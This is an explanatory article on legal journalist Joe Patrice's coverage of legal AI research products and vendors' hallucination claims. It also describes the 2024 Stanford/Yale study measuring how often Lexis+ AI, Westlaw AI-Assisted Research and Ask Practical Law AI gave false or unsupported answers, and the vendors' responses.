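# Joe Patrice on legal AI research tools and vendors' hallucination claims

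## Who is Joe Patrice, and what did legal AI vendors promise?

Joe Patrice is a legal journalist, a former litigator and one of three senior editors at Above the Law, a news site about the legal profession. Since 2023 he has written about artificial intelligence products for lawyers. The main worry about these products is hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact. A lawyer who asks for authority on a point of law may get a case that no court decided, or a real case that holds something else. From 2023 the leading sellers of legal research software told customers that their products avoided this problem, in terms that ranged from sweeping to very narrow.

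### Patrice and Above the Law

Patrice studied economics and political science at the University of Oregon and law at New York University. From 2001 he worked as a litigator at the global firm Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton and the smaller Lankler Siffert & Wohl. His clients in criminal and civil matters included individuals, institutions and foreign states, according to his Above the Law author page, *Joe Patrice*. He left practice in 2012 to write and joined Above the Law the next year. In an interview with State of Digital Publishing, he recalled paying off his student loans, asking himself what he enjoyed about being a lawyer, and answering "research and writing". He also wanted a job where he could be "as caustic as possible".

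He has two regular outlets besides the site. He and his then colleague Elie Mystal began hosting the podcast *Thinking Like A Lawyer* on March 12, 2015, according to iCrowdNewswire's *Above the Law and Legal Talk Network Celebrate Thinking Like A Lawyer* (2025). Patrice stayed after Mystal left in 2020, and Legal Talk Network's *Joe Patrice* lists episodes up to November 25, 2026. He also appears on Legaltech Week, a live Friday discussion of legal technology news. Ambrogi's *Did You Miss the Legaltech Week 2026 Predictions Show?* (2026) lists him among seven panelists that January. His speaker biography for a legal technology conference, ABA Techshow's *Joe Patrice*, includes the jokes that he "thrives on lawyers embarrassing themselves" and that ChatGPT has made his work easier. Outside journalism, he is managing director at RPN Executive Search, according to the biography line under his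 *LexisNexis Ushers In New Era For Legal AI* (2025).

Above the Law launched in 2006 and belongs to the publisher Breaking Media. It promises readers "a behind-the-scenes look at the world of law", but mixes news about firms, judges and law schools with a good deal of mockery. The ABA Journal's *Above the Law* calls the site's posts "irreverent and muckraking". The site is free to read and funded by advertisers, including companies whose products Patrice reviews.

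LexisNexis is one of them. Above the Law's *Inside Lexis+ AI*, labeled "Sponsored Content", is an interview with a LexisNexis product manager, illustrated with the company's own images and ending with an invitation to request a free trial. A 2026 item on Above the Law about a law firm's use of LexisNexis software has the byline "The LexisNexis Pressroom". Sponsored items also appear among Patrice's articles on his author page. One, listed among his August 2026 posts, advertised Protégé, a newer LexisNexis assistant, as "the only legal AI tool that delivers work you can trust". Being listed there does not mean he wrote it, and there is no evidence that advertising has shaped what he writes. But a favorable sentence about Lexis+ AI on Above the Law may come from LexisNexis, so the byline and label matter when citing the site for Patrice's opinion.

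### How a legal research tool produces an answer

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers by predicting likely words. On its own, it doesn't look anything up. Legal citations have a regular form (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page, a year), and a model can produce one whether or not the case exists. For a famous case, the likely words are usually correct because the training text repeats them often. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that the training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can give a plausible but wrong year. Their paper is the journal version of a 2024 Stanford study that tested several of the products described below. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions over a brief that cited fictional cases from ChatGPT.

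Another weakness is that a model on its own contains no information about rulings issued after its training. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind several early legal products, drew only on public information up to September 2021, according to *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys*, a 2023 post by Casetext, the startup that built CoCounsel.

Vendors responded to both weaknesses with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system searches a database and the model then writes an answer from the documents found. For one question in the Stanford test, a RAG system would first search for documents on whether a private party may sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in voting, in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court for seven central states. It would then write its answer from those documents. The researchers included this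 question because a recent ruling had changed the answer.

The software first runs a search. A lawyer types a question in ordinary English, and the software passes it, perhaps reworded, to the database, as LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023) describes. A simple system looks for documents that share words with the question. Some products also turn texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning near one another. This kind of search can find an opinion about a "private right of action" even if the lawyer never typed the phrase.

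Next, the software ranks the results and keeps those at the top, because the database may hold millions of documents and the model needs only a handful. For the voting question, a good selection would include the text of Section 2 and the recent Eighth Circuit ruling. The software may then cut each document down to the passages that seem relevant to the question. If the new ruling ranks too low, the model writes its answer without it, possibly using an older case that reached the opposite conclusion.

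The model then drafts an answer using the lawyer's question, the chosen passages and an instruction to keep to them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, and working from training alone to a closed-book exam. The model still composes its answer by predicting words. The passages make a faithful answer much more likely, but the model can still misread one or attach it to the wrong claim.

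Last, the software links the citations in the draft to documents in the vendor's database. In Westlaw's tool, the links are footnotes to the passages behind the answer. LexisNexis also checks the citations against Shepard's, its citator, which shows whether a case is still good law. A working link is good evidence that the cited document exists, but the lawyer has to read the document to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

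### The products and their owners

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have long had what the preprint of the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) calls "a virtual duopoly" over legal research in the United States. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis belongs to the information group RELX. Between them, the two companies came to own four of the five products relevant here.

| Product | Owner | Launch | Material it searches |
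|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | Casetext, then Thomson Reuters | March 2023 | Casetext's database of cases, statutes, regulations and codes |
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | October 2023 | Cases, codes, agency decisions, treatises and practice guides |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Thomson Reuters | November 2023 | Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, with its editors' notes on them |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Thomson Reuters | January 2024 | Practical Law, a library of guidance by the company's attorney-editors |

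Casetext got to market first because OpenAI gave it GPT-4 before the public release, according to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*. Thomson Reuters bought the startup in August 2023 for $650 million in cash, the ABA Journal reported, and used the CoCounsel name across its product range. It sold AI-Assisted Research as part of Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, so "CoCounsel" does not always mean Casetext's original assistant from late 2023 onward. By spring 2026, Thomson Reuters counted one million CoCounsel users in 107 countries, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legalweek 2026* (2026). LexisNexis has since retired the Lexis+ AI name, and Lexis+ with Protégé "fully replaces" the product, according to a LawSites report that Xira (2026) reposted.

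The fifth product, Harvey, comes from a startup of the same name that has no long-standing research database. OpenAI's Startup Fund backed the company, which formed an alliance with the accounting and consulting firm PwC in March 2023, according to National Magazine's *Law's AI revolution is here*.

### What the vendors promised

Casetext made the broadest claim. In a 2023 statement that Magesh and colleagues reprint, it wrote that "CoCounsel does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate,'" because its controls either limited the assistant to "known, reliable data sources" or kept it from answering. In another post that year, Casetext said the same design left "no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". Neither sentence mentions citations, so taken at face value they cover everything the assistant writes, including what it says the law is and what it says a real case decided.

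These sentences omit that the promise applied only to CoCounsel's trained skills, such as searching data or drafting a memo. CoCounsel also offered an open chat much like ChatGPT, but users had to switch off "Safety Mode" to use it, and Casetext warned them not to rely on the results, according to LawSites' *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023).

Even there, Casetext's reasoning has a gap. It argued that an assistant confined to real legal documents cannot make things up, but a model can still summarize a real document wrongly. Casetext seems to have known this, since in the same post where it ruled out any opportunity to hallucinate, it also mentioned a process that screens CoCounsel's output for potential inaccuracies before users see it. The two statements are consistent only if "hallucinate" means outright invention and excludes other mistakes. Casetext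 also cited some 4,000 hours of work on about 30,000 legal questions before launch, but those figures don't measure how often the finished product was wrong.

LexisNexis made a narrower claim in its October 2023 launch announcement. The headline offered "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", a promise that covered only citations with a link. For the rest of the output, LexisNexis said only that Lexis+ AI "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". In a 2024 post, Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management at the company, raised the claim to "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" but conceded that "no Gen AI tool today can deliver 100% accuracy". She advised users to check any citation without a link themselves.

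On a close reading, LexisNexis promised only that a linked citation leads to a real document in its database, not that the document is relevant, that it supports the answer or that the answer is right. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of an imaginary tool that responds to every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school desegregation case. All of its citations would be "hallucination-free" in the company's sense, but nearly all would be useless. The promise still has some value, because a lawyer who cites only linked cases should avoid the embarrassment of the New York brief. But a busy reader could easily mistake it for a much broader promise about answers. On launch day LawSites, a respected legal technology blog, praised Lexis+ AI for what it does not do, "such as hallucinate or expose your data". LexisNexis had not let the blog's author or other journalists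 try the product beforehand.

Erik Lindberg, a senior director of Westlaw product management, made Thomson Reuters' promise in *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, which the Stanford preprint dates to December 2023. He defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and attributed them to tools like ChatGPT. "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", he said, and by checks to ensure that answers "are grounded in good law". Because this promise covers answers, it is broader than the one from LexisNexis. But his definition leaves out partly false answers, such as one that gets the general rule right and the exception wrong, which could still lose a motion. On the same page, Thomson Reuters sensibly tells users to read the cited documents and make sure they support the position taken, which concedes that the documents sometimes will not.

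In a February 2024 interview, which Magesh and colleagues quote, a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG in AI-Assisted Research "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The strength of this claim depends on the definition of hallucination, which had changed. According to the preprint, an executive in that interview appeared to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations and to treat accuracy as a separate matter. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, later acknowledged the ambiguity. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) says that people often define the term narrowly, as fabrication, and Dahn preferred to speak of "errors". If "nearly zero" referred only to fabricated authorities, it could be true of a tool that often misstated the law.

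Thomson Reuters wrote in 2024 that all of Ask Practical Law AI's responses "are based on the expert resources of Practical Law", after referring to "horror stories" of AI that makes things up. That describes what goes into the model but not how faithfully the answer follows it. Magesh and colleagues found no clear evidence from Casetext, LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters to support any of these statements, and they quote no comparable statement from Harvey.

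## How has Patrice covered CoCounsel, Lexis+ AI and Harvey?

Between March 2023 and March 2026, Patrice wrote at least ten articles about these three products, their successors or the companies behind them. He did not report an accuracy test of his own in any of them. He worked from vendor-run demonstrations, briefings, press releases and conversations at trade shows. The closest he came to testing was in March 2023, when Casetext let him choose some of the queries in a demonstration of CoCounsel. The articles are a good guide to what the vendors were showing and how much of the sales pitch he believed, but they contain little evidence about how often the products gave wrong answers.

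### CoCounsel in March 2023

Casetext's chief executive, Jake Heller, and its chief innovation officer, Pablo Arredondo, personally showed Patrice their new assistant, CoCounsel. The headline of his early look in Above the Law (2023) began *Legal AI Knows What It Doesn't Know* and described CoCounsel as the smartest AI there was. The article was similarly admiring.

Patrice started from his experience of preparing witnesses. Many guess because they want to please the lawyer questioning them, and "a speculating witness is, fundamentally, a lying witness". He saw the same fault in ChatGPT. Arredondo told Patrice that when he tested another AI system, it contradicted him about a case he had litigated himself, then supplied a made-up link as proof. Patrice was most impressed by CoCounsel's "ability to know what it doesn't know".

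Patrice saw CoCounsel turn a legal research question in plain English into several searches, summarize the results and give access to the cases. He thought a junior lawyer would work in much the same way. He was more impressed by other tasks, such as a deposition outline for a hypothetical bribery case. The outline used the parties' names and covered the elements of the claim, and he thought it would save an hour of drudgery.

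Patrice put his own queries to CoCounsel in a document review exercise on a set of Barack Obama's speeches. He asked whether Obama had told a joke or alluded to a tragedy, and what the speeches showed about Obama's views on immigration. When a line might have been funny but wasn't clearly a joke, CoCounsel marked it as uncertain, gave a reason and linked to the passage.

Such a warning matters even more in legal research, where the right answer is sometimes that the search found nothing. Suppose a lawyer asks for an appeals court decision that excuses a late filing because of a software failure, and no such decision exists. An invented case would give the lawyer a false authority and keep the lawyer from learning that no court has decided the point. A lawyer who knows the search found nothing can try other terms, argue from similar cases or tell the client that the question is open.

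But the warning helps only when the software detects the problem. If the search finds a case that looks relevant but that a later court has overruled, the model can write an answer from it and may not indicate any uncertainty. Declining too often is also a problem, since a tool that declined every question would be worthless even though it would never misstate the law.

Patrice saw an easier version of the problem. The speeches were a fixed set of documents, and he could click through to any passage that CoCounsel had flagged. He gave no example of CoCounsel reporting that it had found no authority on a legal research question. One demonstration by the company's own executives is weak evidence for his conclusion that CoCounsel would "transparently provide the attorney with a full grasp" of what it did and did not know.

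On reliability more generally, Patrice quoted Casetext, which gave him figures for training and testing and said that more than 400 lawyers had tried CoCounsel before launch and used it over 50,000 times. Those numbers show that lawyers found it worth using, but the passage he quoted includes no error rate. Patrice repeated the company's claim without checking it, though he expected lawyers to review the results as they would a summer associate's work.

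Later that month, in a second article on Above the Law, he reported that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam and that CoCounsel now ran on GPT-4. The model passed both the multiple-choice and written portions and beat the average human score. Casetext had worked on the experiment with Dan Katz and Michael Bommarito, the researchers who had earlier found that GPT-3.5 could not pass. Patrice relayed the announcement, called CoCounsel's help with legal tasks "ridiculously impressive" and spent much of the article mocking the exam.

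Patrice thought the model's bar exam result mattered less than the structure Casetext had built around the model to keep it from misleading attorneys. He didn't treat the result as proof that the product was reliable, and wrote that plenty of people who pass the bar shouldn't be lawyers. His caution was sensible, because the exam doesn't require candidates to search a legal database and cite what they find. A model could do very well on it and still invent cases in a research memo.

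### Lexis+ AI and Protégé

Patrice had much less information about Lexis+ AI when LexisNexis launched it in October 2023. The company had shown glimpses of the product for months and briefed the press that week. His launch article for Above the Law listed the features in the company's words and noted that the product combined several models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. He wrote that the product drew on the Lexis archives to avoid a "hallucinatory nightmare" that could ruin a trial.

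That sentence describes the design's purpose. Patrice didn't write that it worked, and he didn't repeat the company's phrase "hallucination-free". He gave only a tentative verdict, that Lexis+ AI "appears to deliver fast, actionable results". He then told readers that the press hadn't been able to use the tool and asked those with access to write to him about how it handled their real tasks. He was more open about what he didn't know in this article than in any of his other launch coverage.

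He was less guarded about Protégé, which LexisNexis put on general sale in January 2025. He repeated the company's description of it as "agentic", a term for software that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal instead of answering one request at a time. He also reported that more than 50 customers had helped to develop it, and predicted that firms "should reap the benefit of consistent, high-quality drafts" because tools like Protégé improve their own output.

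He gave no sign of having used Protégé, and the prediction seems to rest on the vendor's account. In the same article he said generative AI's biggest problem is that it makes things up "by design". But he didn't ask whether Protégé had solved that problem, or what happens when software that can make things up also chooses the next steps. If it misreads a case at the first step, a draft several steps later may depend on that mistake.

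### Doubts about "agentic" AI

By June 2025 Patrice had become more skeptical of the word "agentic." Thomson Reuters had shown him a new version of CoCounsel that it promised would plan, reason and act. In Above the Law's *‘Agentic’ AI Is The Hot Buzzword*, he described a more modest product that takes a lawyer's case file and follows a vetted series of steps to suggest possible claims, find relevant Practical Law material and draft a complaint.

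"That's useful!" Patrice wrote of the Thomson Reuters features, and he was glad that they looked less independent than advertised. He argued that law firms don't let a third-year associate from Harvard make decisions alone, so they were unlikely to want software that did. He welcomed the company's assurance that people would oversee the process "for safety, accuracy, and accountability", but he could not have checked it in ordinary use because the features weren't out yet. Thomson Reuters would say only that they were coming sometime that year.

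He returned to the subject after the International Legal Technology Association's August 2025 conference, where LexisNexis showed a similar feature. In *Agentic AI Is The 'Fetch' Of Legal Tech*, his follow-up for Above the Law, he compared the Thomson Reuters product to "a batch file", a simple script that runs a list of commands in order. He thought a user could get the same result by typing one long request into a chatbot with access to valid legal research. LexisNexis explained that it used different models for different steps. Patrice accepted the point but called this "professionally designed prompting".

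Patrice objected to the marketing and worried that the buzzword would scare lawyers away from useful tools. He did give the vendors credit for the effort it takes to make an automated process work correctly every time. A conference demonstration can't show whether theirs did, because vendors choose examples that work.

*Dispatches From The AI Bubble* (Above the Law, 2025), Patrice's second report from the conference, looked at the companies that supply the models. Most products in the exhibit hall depended on OpenAI, Anthropic or another large developer, and he doubted that all of those developers could earn enough to justify their valuations. LexisNexis told attendees that it evaluated models constantly and could switch quickly. GPT-5 had not impressed it enough to change its mix of models. Thomson Reuters was investing in small language models for law through Safe Sign Technologies, which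 it had acquired.

Patrice saw this as a shrewd hedge. He added that Thomson Reuters would have a model it could run far more cheaply and "more accurately based on a cleaner training regimen". He drew an analogy with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for inexpensive models, but cited no test of the Safe Sign models. Cleaner training text might well help, but a small model can also be worse at following a complicated argument, so his claim about accuracy is a guess.

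LexisNexis expanded Protégé in December 2025 to combine its own content, customers' documents and open-web material in one product. Patrice covered the expansion, working from the press release, in *LexisNexis Protégé Announces Glow-Up*, which Xira (2025) reposted. He liked the idea of using the assistant to test arguments, and he liked the new "Best Fit" mode, which picks a model for each request. He reasoned that the company's engineers had spent more time comparing models than any midlevel associate would. He also thought a general chatbot inside the Lexis platform might stop a tired junior lawyer from pasting client secrets into ChatGPT.

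These are good reasons to buy the product, though they concern convenience and confidentiality more than accuracy. Patrice didn't discuss how adding the open web might affect the answers, which matters because the company's promise about linked citations covered a database that doesn't include web pages. His main worry was that instant answers would leave lawyers less time to rethink the question. He wrote that the trouble was "not that the AI will steer lawyers wrong", but he was setting that risk aside to discuss another, so the line is poor evidence that he had found Protégé accurate.

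### Harvey and the alliance with LexisNexis

Harvey gained access to a large legal database in June 2025 through an alliance with LexisNexis. In its announcement, LexisNexis (2025) promised Harvey's customers answers based on American case law and statutes, with Shepard's citations. The two companies also planned to build workflows for motions to dismiss, which ask a court to throw out a claim at an early stage, and motions for summary judgment, which ask it to decide without a trial. They already had a financial connection, because RELX had invested in Harvey's recent $300 million funding round, according to LawNext's *How LexisNexis and Harvey Are Partnering to Reshape Legal AI* (2025).

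LexisNexis's own models write these research answers inside Harvey, so any errors in LexisNexis's search or models carry over to Harvey.

An article on Above the Law (2025) raised a good objection to the motion workflows. Its author feared that the software would find "the good case while overlooking the great one", and that lawyers would be reluctant to take apart a draft that already looked finished. The author also expected the two companies to merge. The tone resembles Patrice's, but no byline confirms that he wrote it, so these opinions may not be his. Stephen Embry, a lawyer and blogger, wrote another Above the Law article about the company, *When Harvey Talks Competition, Legal Tech Better Listen*.

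Patrice's *Harvey Begins Law School Program To Get Students Hooked* (Above the Law, August 2025) covered the partnerships Harvey had announced with the law schools at Stanford, UCLA, NYU and Notre Dame. He compared the program to a drug dealer's free sample and to the free Westlaw and Lexis passwords that have long built brand loyalty among students. He thought Harvey's rivals would now have to respond and spend heavily fighting for market share before the bubble burst.

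He also worried that making students "test subjects" could shape how the profession used AI for years, when lawyers had not yet worked out how it should fit into their practice, especially ethically. Even so, he would count the program a success if all it did was teach students to use legal-specific AI rather than give client information to ChatGPT "so it can hallucinate up some fake cases". This implies that Harvey is safer with client information and less likely to invent cases, but he gave no evidence about Harvey's accuracy and didn't mention using the product.

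Patrice made his most pointed remarks about Harvey in March 2026, in *Legalweek 2026: The AI Bubble Literally Pops*, his report from a large legal technology conference in New York. Harvey had decorated an awards event with black balloons for guests to pop in search of a prize. Patrice wasn't there but had heard about it, and he questioned the imagery for "a legal AI wrapper with a valuation somewhere around the GDP of Liechtenstein". A wrapper is a product built around another company's model. Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI* explains that Harvey and its rival Legora both run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

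Patrice saw a risk that a supplier could become a competitor. Anthropic had released a legal plugin weeks earlier. He thought it wasn't ready for serious use, but he took it as a warning that the big AI developers could enter the market whenever they chose. He also repeated a theory that investors were backing companies like Harvey hoping that OpenAI or Anthropic would eventually buy them.

None of this directly shows whether Harvey's answers are right, since an overpriced company can sell an accurate product. News about a vendor's business is relevant to accuracy when the vendor changes its underlying model, because a good test result with the old model may not hold for the new one. Patrice didn't make that argument, and he didn't call Harvey's answers accurate or inaccurate in either article about the company.

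Such doubts have not deterred investors so far. In August 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* that the valuation under discussion was 40% higher than five months before. Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* that the company raised $550 million in September and had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue. Harvey had also introduced Tenet, an open-weight model that it had trained further, which may make it somewhat less dependent on the big AI developers.

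## What did the 2024 Stanford study find, and how did Patrice respond?

In May 2024, six researchers at Stanford and Yale published the first independent measurements of these products. Lexis+ AI gave a false or unsupported answer to about one in six of their questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research to about one in three. The researchers did not test Harvey or CoCounsel. Patrice is not known to have commented on the results, but four months earlier he had written about the same group's study of general chatbots, and he thought then that legal products had nearly solved the hallucination problem.

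### How the test worked

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them with the Open Science Foundation on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so they could not later keep only the questions that made a product look bad. They did try one question early, and they reworded a few during the test to get a more factual answer. They report that the hallucination rates are substantially the same without the reworded questions.

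Eighty questions covered general research, including 20 from a bar exam course and 20 on basic rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. One asked whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake for the software to catch. In one, the user asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

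The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation in each legal tool. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions, without a database to search, and told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless it had to. That instruction probably made GPT-4 decline fewer questions and give more wrong answers, so its results may not match what an ordinary ChatGPT user saw at the time.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. To check their grading, a fourth person who had seen only the written rules regraded a random sample of 48 answers. The two sets of grades matched 85.4% of the time, which the researchers call substantial agreement, but they differed on about one answer in seven.

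### What counted as a hallucination

The graders first checked whether an answer was correct, then whether its sources supported it. Suppose the question is whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right, is accurate. One that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, because the case is real but does not support the claim. One that says yes and cites nothing is incomplete. Refusals and irrelevant replies also count as incomplete. An answer that says no is incorrect.

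The researchers counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. One false statement made the whole answer a hallucination, even if the rest was right. They graded more leniently in other ways. A partial answer passed if nothing in it was false. On the questions with a built-in mistake, a tool could also pass by declining to answer and reporting that it had found no relevant sources.

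### The results

The researchers published GPT-4's full results only as a chart. *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter article from AI for Lawyers, gives those results as numbers. The first three columns below show what a lawyer could expect from 100 questions like those in the test. The last column shows the share of answers that were hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
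|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 8 | 43 | 47% |

Lexis+ AI did best by a clear margin, but a lawyer who asked it 100 of these questions would get 82 direct answers, 17 of them wrong or misgrounded, and would have to check all 82 to reliably find those 17. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate only because it answered so few questions. When it answered, it was wrong or misgrounded almost as often as GPT-4. The researchers attributed its many incomplete answers to its small library, which holds practice articles but no cases or statutes.

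Retrieval seemed to help, since all three legal tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. But much of the advantage of Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI came from giving fewer direct answers.

These figures are approximate. With 202 questions, the usual margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI's 17% and six or seven for Westlaw's 33%. Sources also differ by about a point. *AI on Trial* (2024), Stanford HAI's own summary, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate at more than 34%. These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between the two tools.

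Part of that gap is probably due to length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. By that rough estimate, length explains about half the gap. Longer answers also take lawyers more time to check.

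The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and they say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions about recent or local law than for general research questions, which included bar exam questions. The tools were most accurate on questions with a built-in mistake, even though one might have expected them to accept the user's error.

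None of these rates apply to Harvey or to the CoCounsel assistant that Casetext showed Patrice in 2023. The researchers said startups such as Harvey restricted access even more than the two big companies did. The law firm Paul Weiss tested Harvey for nearly a year and a half but produced no hard metrics, partly because checking the output took so much work. Thomson Reuters has called AI-Assisted Research a "CoCounsel skill", but the Westlaw result covers only that feature.

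### The argument over the first version

The results came out in two stages. Magesh, Surani and colleagues announced the first version of *AI on Trial* on May 23, 2024. It compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's tool. LawSites reported that 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers were accurate, against 18% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

Critics objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong Thomson Reuters product to test. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) argued the next day that the researchers had looked for case law in the wrong data. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool one of the paper's example questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the premise, but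 the Westlaw tool correctly answered that she did not dissent. The researchers had used that question only as a trial and did not count it in their results.

Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the Westlaw tool and had not received it. He told LawSites that it "should not be incumbent on academic researchers alone" to show whether commercial products are reliable. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes. It also wanted benchmarks and definitions to be set "in partnership with those working in the industry".

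The critics were right that the first version of the study could not show which company had the better research tool. It was still a fair check on Ask Practical Law AI, since Thomson Reuters had advertised the underlying library as a source of accurate answers in all major practice areas. The company also had little basis to complain about the choice of product, because it had withheld the other product.

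Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its flagship Westlaw tool. They ran their questions on it from May 23 to 27 and published the new results on May 30. The critics had been right about the method, but LawSites wrote that the Westlaw product "did not fare well". It was more than twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Lambert called the updated paper "rigorous and insightful" in *Legal AI Under the Microscope* (2024). He had told Steven Lerner of Law360 Pulse that he supported independent testing but feared that the Stanford study "may have put a stain on academics" who do it.

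The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* accepted the paper in March 2025 and published it that April. The main findings had not changed.

### How the vendors replied

LexisNexis disputed the hallucination rate but was willing to use the comparison. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis found a much lower rate. He said an upgrade released in late April, after the test, had fixed many of the problems. That may be true, and the researchers agree that their results do not cover the upgraded version, but he gave LawSites no figures that an outsider could check.

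On June 1, LexisNexis advertised in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) that Lexis+ AI was accurate at "more than three times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. This was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was accurate at about one and a half times the rate of the Westlaw tool, whose results had come out two days earlier.

Thomson Reuters thanked the Stanford team in its reply to the updated paper. It also claimed about 90% accuracy for AI-Assisted Research, according to *The Docket* (2024), a newsletter from the investor TLTF. The claim could be compatible with Stanford's 42% if customers ask easier questions or the company grades less strictly. An outsider would need the company's questions and grading rules to judge whether it is.

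In August 2024, Mike Dahn of Westlaw argued that a single error rate lumps together mistakes that do very different amounts of harm. He preferred the word "errors" because it covers more than fabrication. Some answers are right but have a footnote that does not support them, and others are correct except for one wrong statement. Dahn thought these mistakes did little harm because a researcher who reads the cited law will notice them. Answers that are wrong from start to finish are more dangerous, and he conceded that reading the cited sources does not always expose them. He said these were "quite rare in our testing" but gave no rate.

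Dahn has a point about severity, because the Stanford figures give a misplaced footnote the same weight as a wrong answer to the whole question. But his assurance depends on lawyers reading the sources. Looking up an invented case is enough to show that it doesn't exist, whereas the researchers thought a real case cited for the wrong point was potentially more dangerous because it is harder to spot.

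He also wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. By then customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. At the company's own figure of 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

### Was the definition too broad?

Pfeifer told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", though he said LexisNexis valued their framework. Many lawyers use the word only for invented cases, so someone who reads that Westlaw's tool hallucinated a third of the time could easily think it made up a case in a third of its answers. The headline rates do not show how often the tools invented cases.

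Dahn claimed that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", then added, in a remark LawSites printed in full, that "we don't see very often a made-up case name". If "hallucinations" means only made-up cases, both his claim and the LexisNexis promise about linked citations could be consistent with the Stanford results. Magesh and colleagues mention a separate report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, but they do not say whether those citations had links.

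The objection matters much less to a lawyer deciding whether to rely on an answer, because the accuracy figures don't depend on how one defines a hallucination. Lexis+ AI gave correct and properly supported answers to 65% of these questions, and Westlaw's tool did so for 42%. A narrower definition would reclassify some bad answers without making them more useful in a brief. Thomson Reuters had also invited a broader test by defining hallucinations in 2023 to include false responses, not just invented cases.

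### What Patrice said

Patrice's only known comments on Stanford's work are from January 2024 and are about the group's earlier study, which found that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. In his Above the Law article *Journalists Figure Out This Morning That ChatGPT Screws Up Legal Questions* (2024), he mostly made fun of reporters for treating this as news, but he called the study useful because it put numbers on "what we all already knew".

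He was much more hopeful about products built for lawyers. He wrote that with trusted data and guardrails taking over, "we're already almost past the hallucination problem". He expected lawyers to stick to those tools, and thought the warning about ChatGPT mattered more for people handling legal problems without a lawyer.

Patrice was too optimistic by the Stanford definition, as the results that May showed. But he seems to have meant invented cases, because he then said that developers of legal products were now working on accuracy, including separating a court's holding from its passing remarks. That was a good guess about where the tools would have trouble, since the researchers found that they often misstated what a court had held. But he mistakenly treated accuracy as a detail to fix after the main problem was solved, even though a misread holding can harm a client as much as a fake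 case.

Patrice had a chance to revisit the subject on May 31, the day after the Westlaw results came out, when Legaltech Week discussed the study for about 25 minutes. According to the episode listing in Chartable's *Stanford study of LexisNexis and TR, AAA acquisition, and livestreamed crimes* (2024), "many" of the panelists had picked the study as their top story. Patrice's listed pick was a man who livestreamed himself driving with a suspended license. No transcript of the discussion is known, nor is any article by Patrice on the May 2024 study, so his view of its results remains unknown.

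### Tests since 2024

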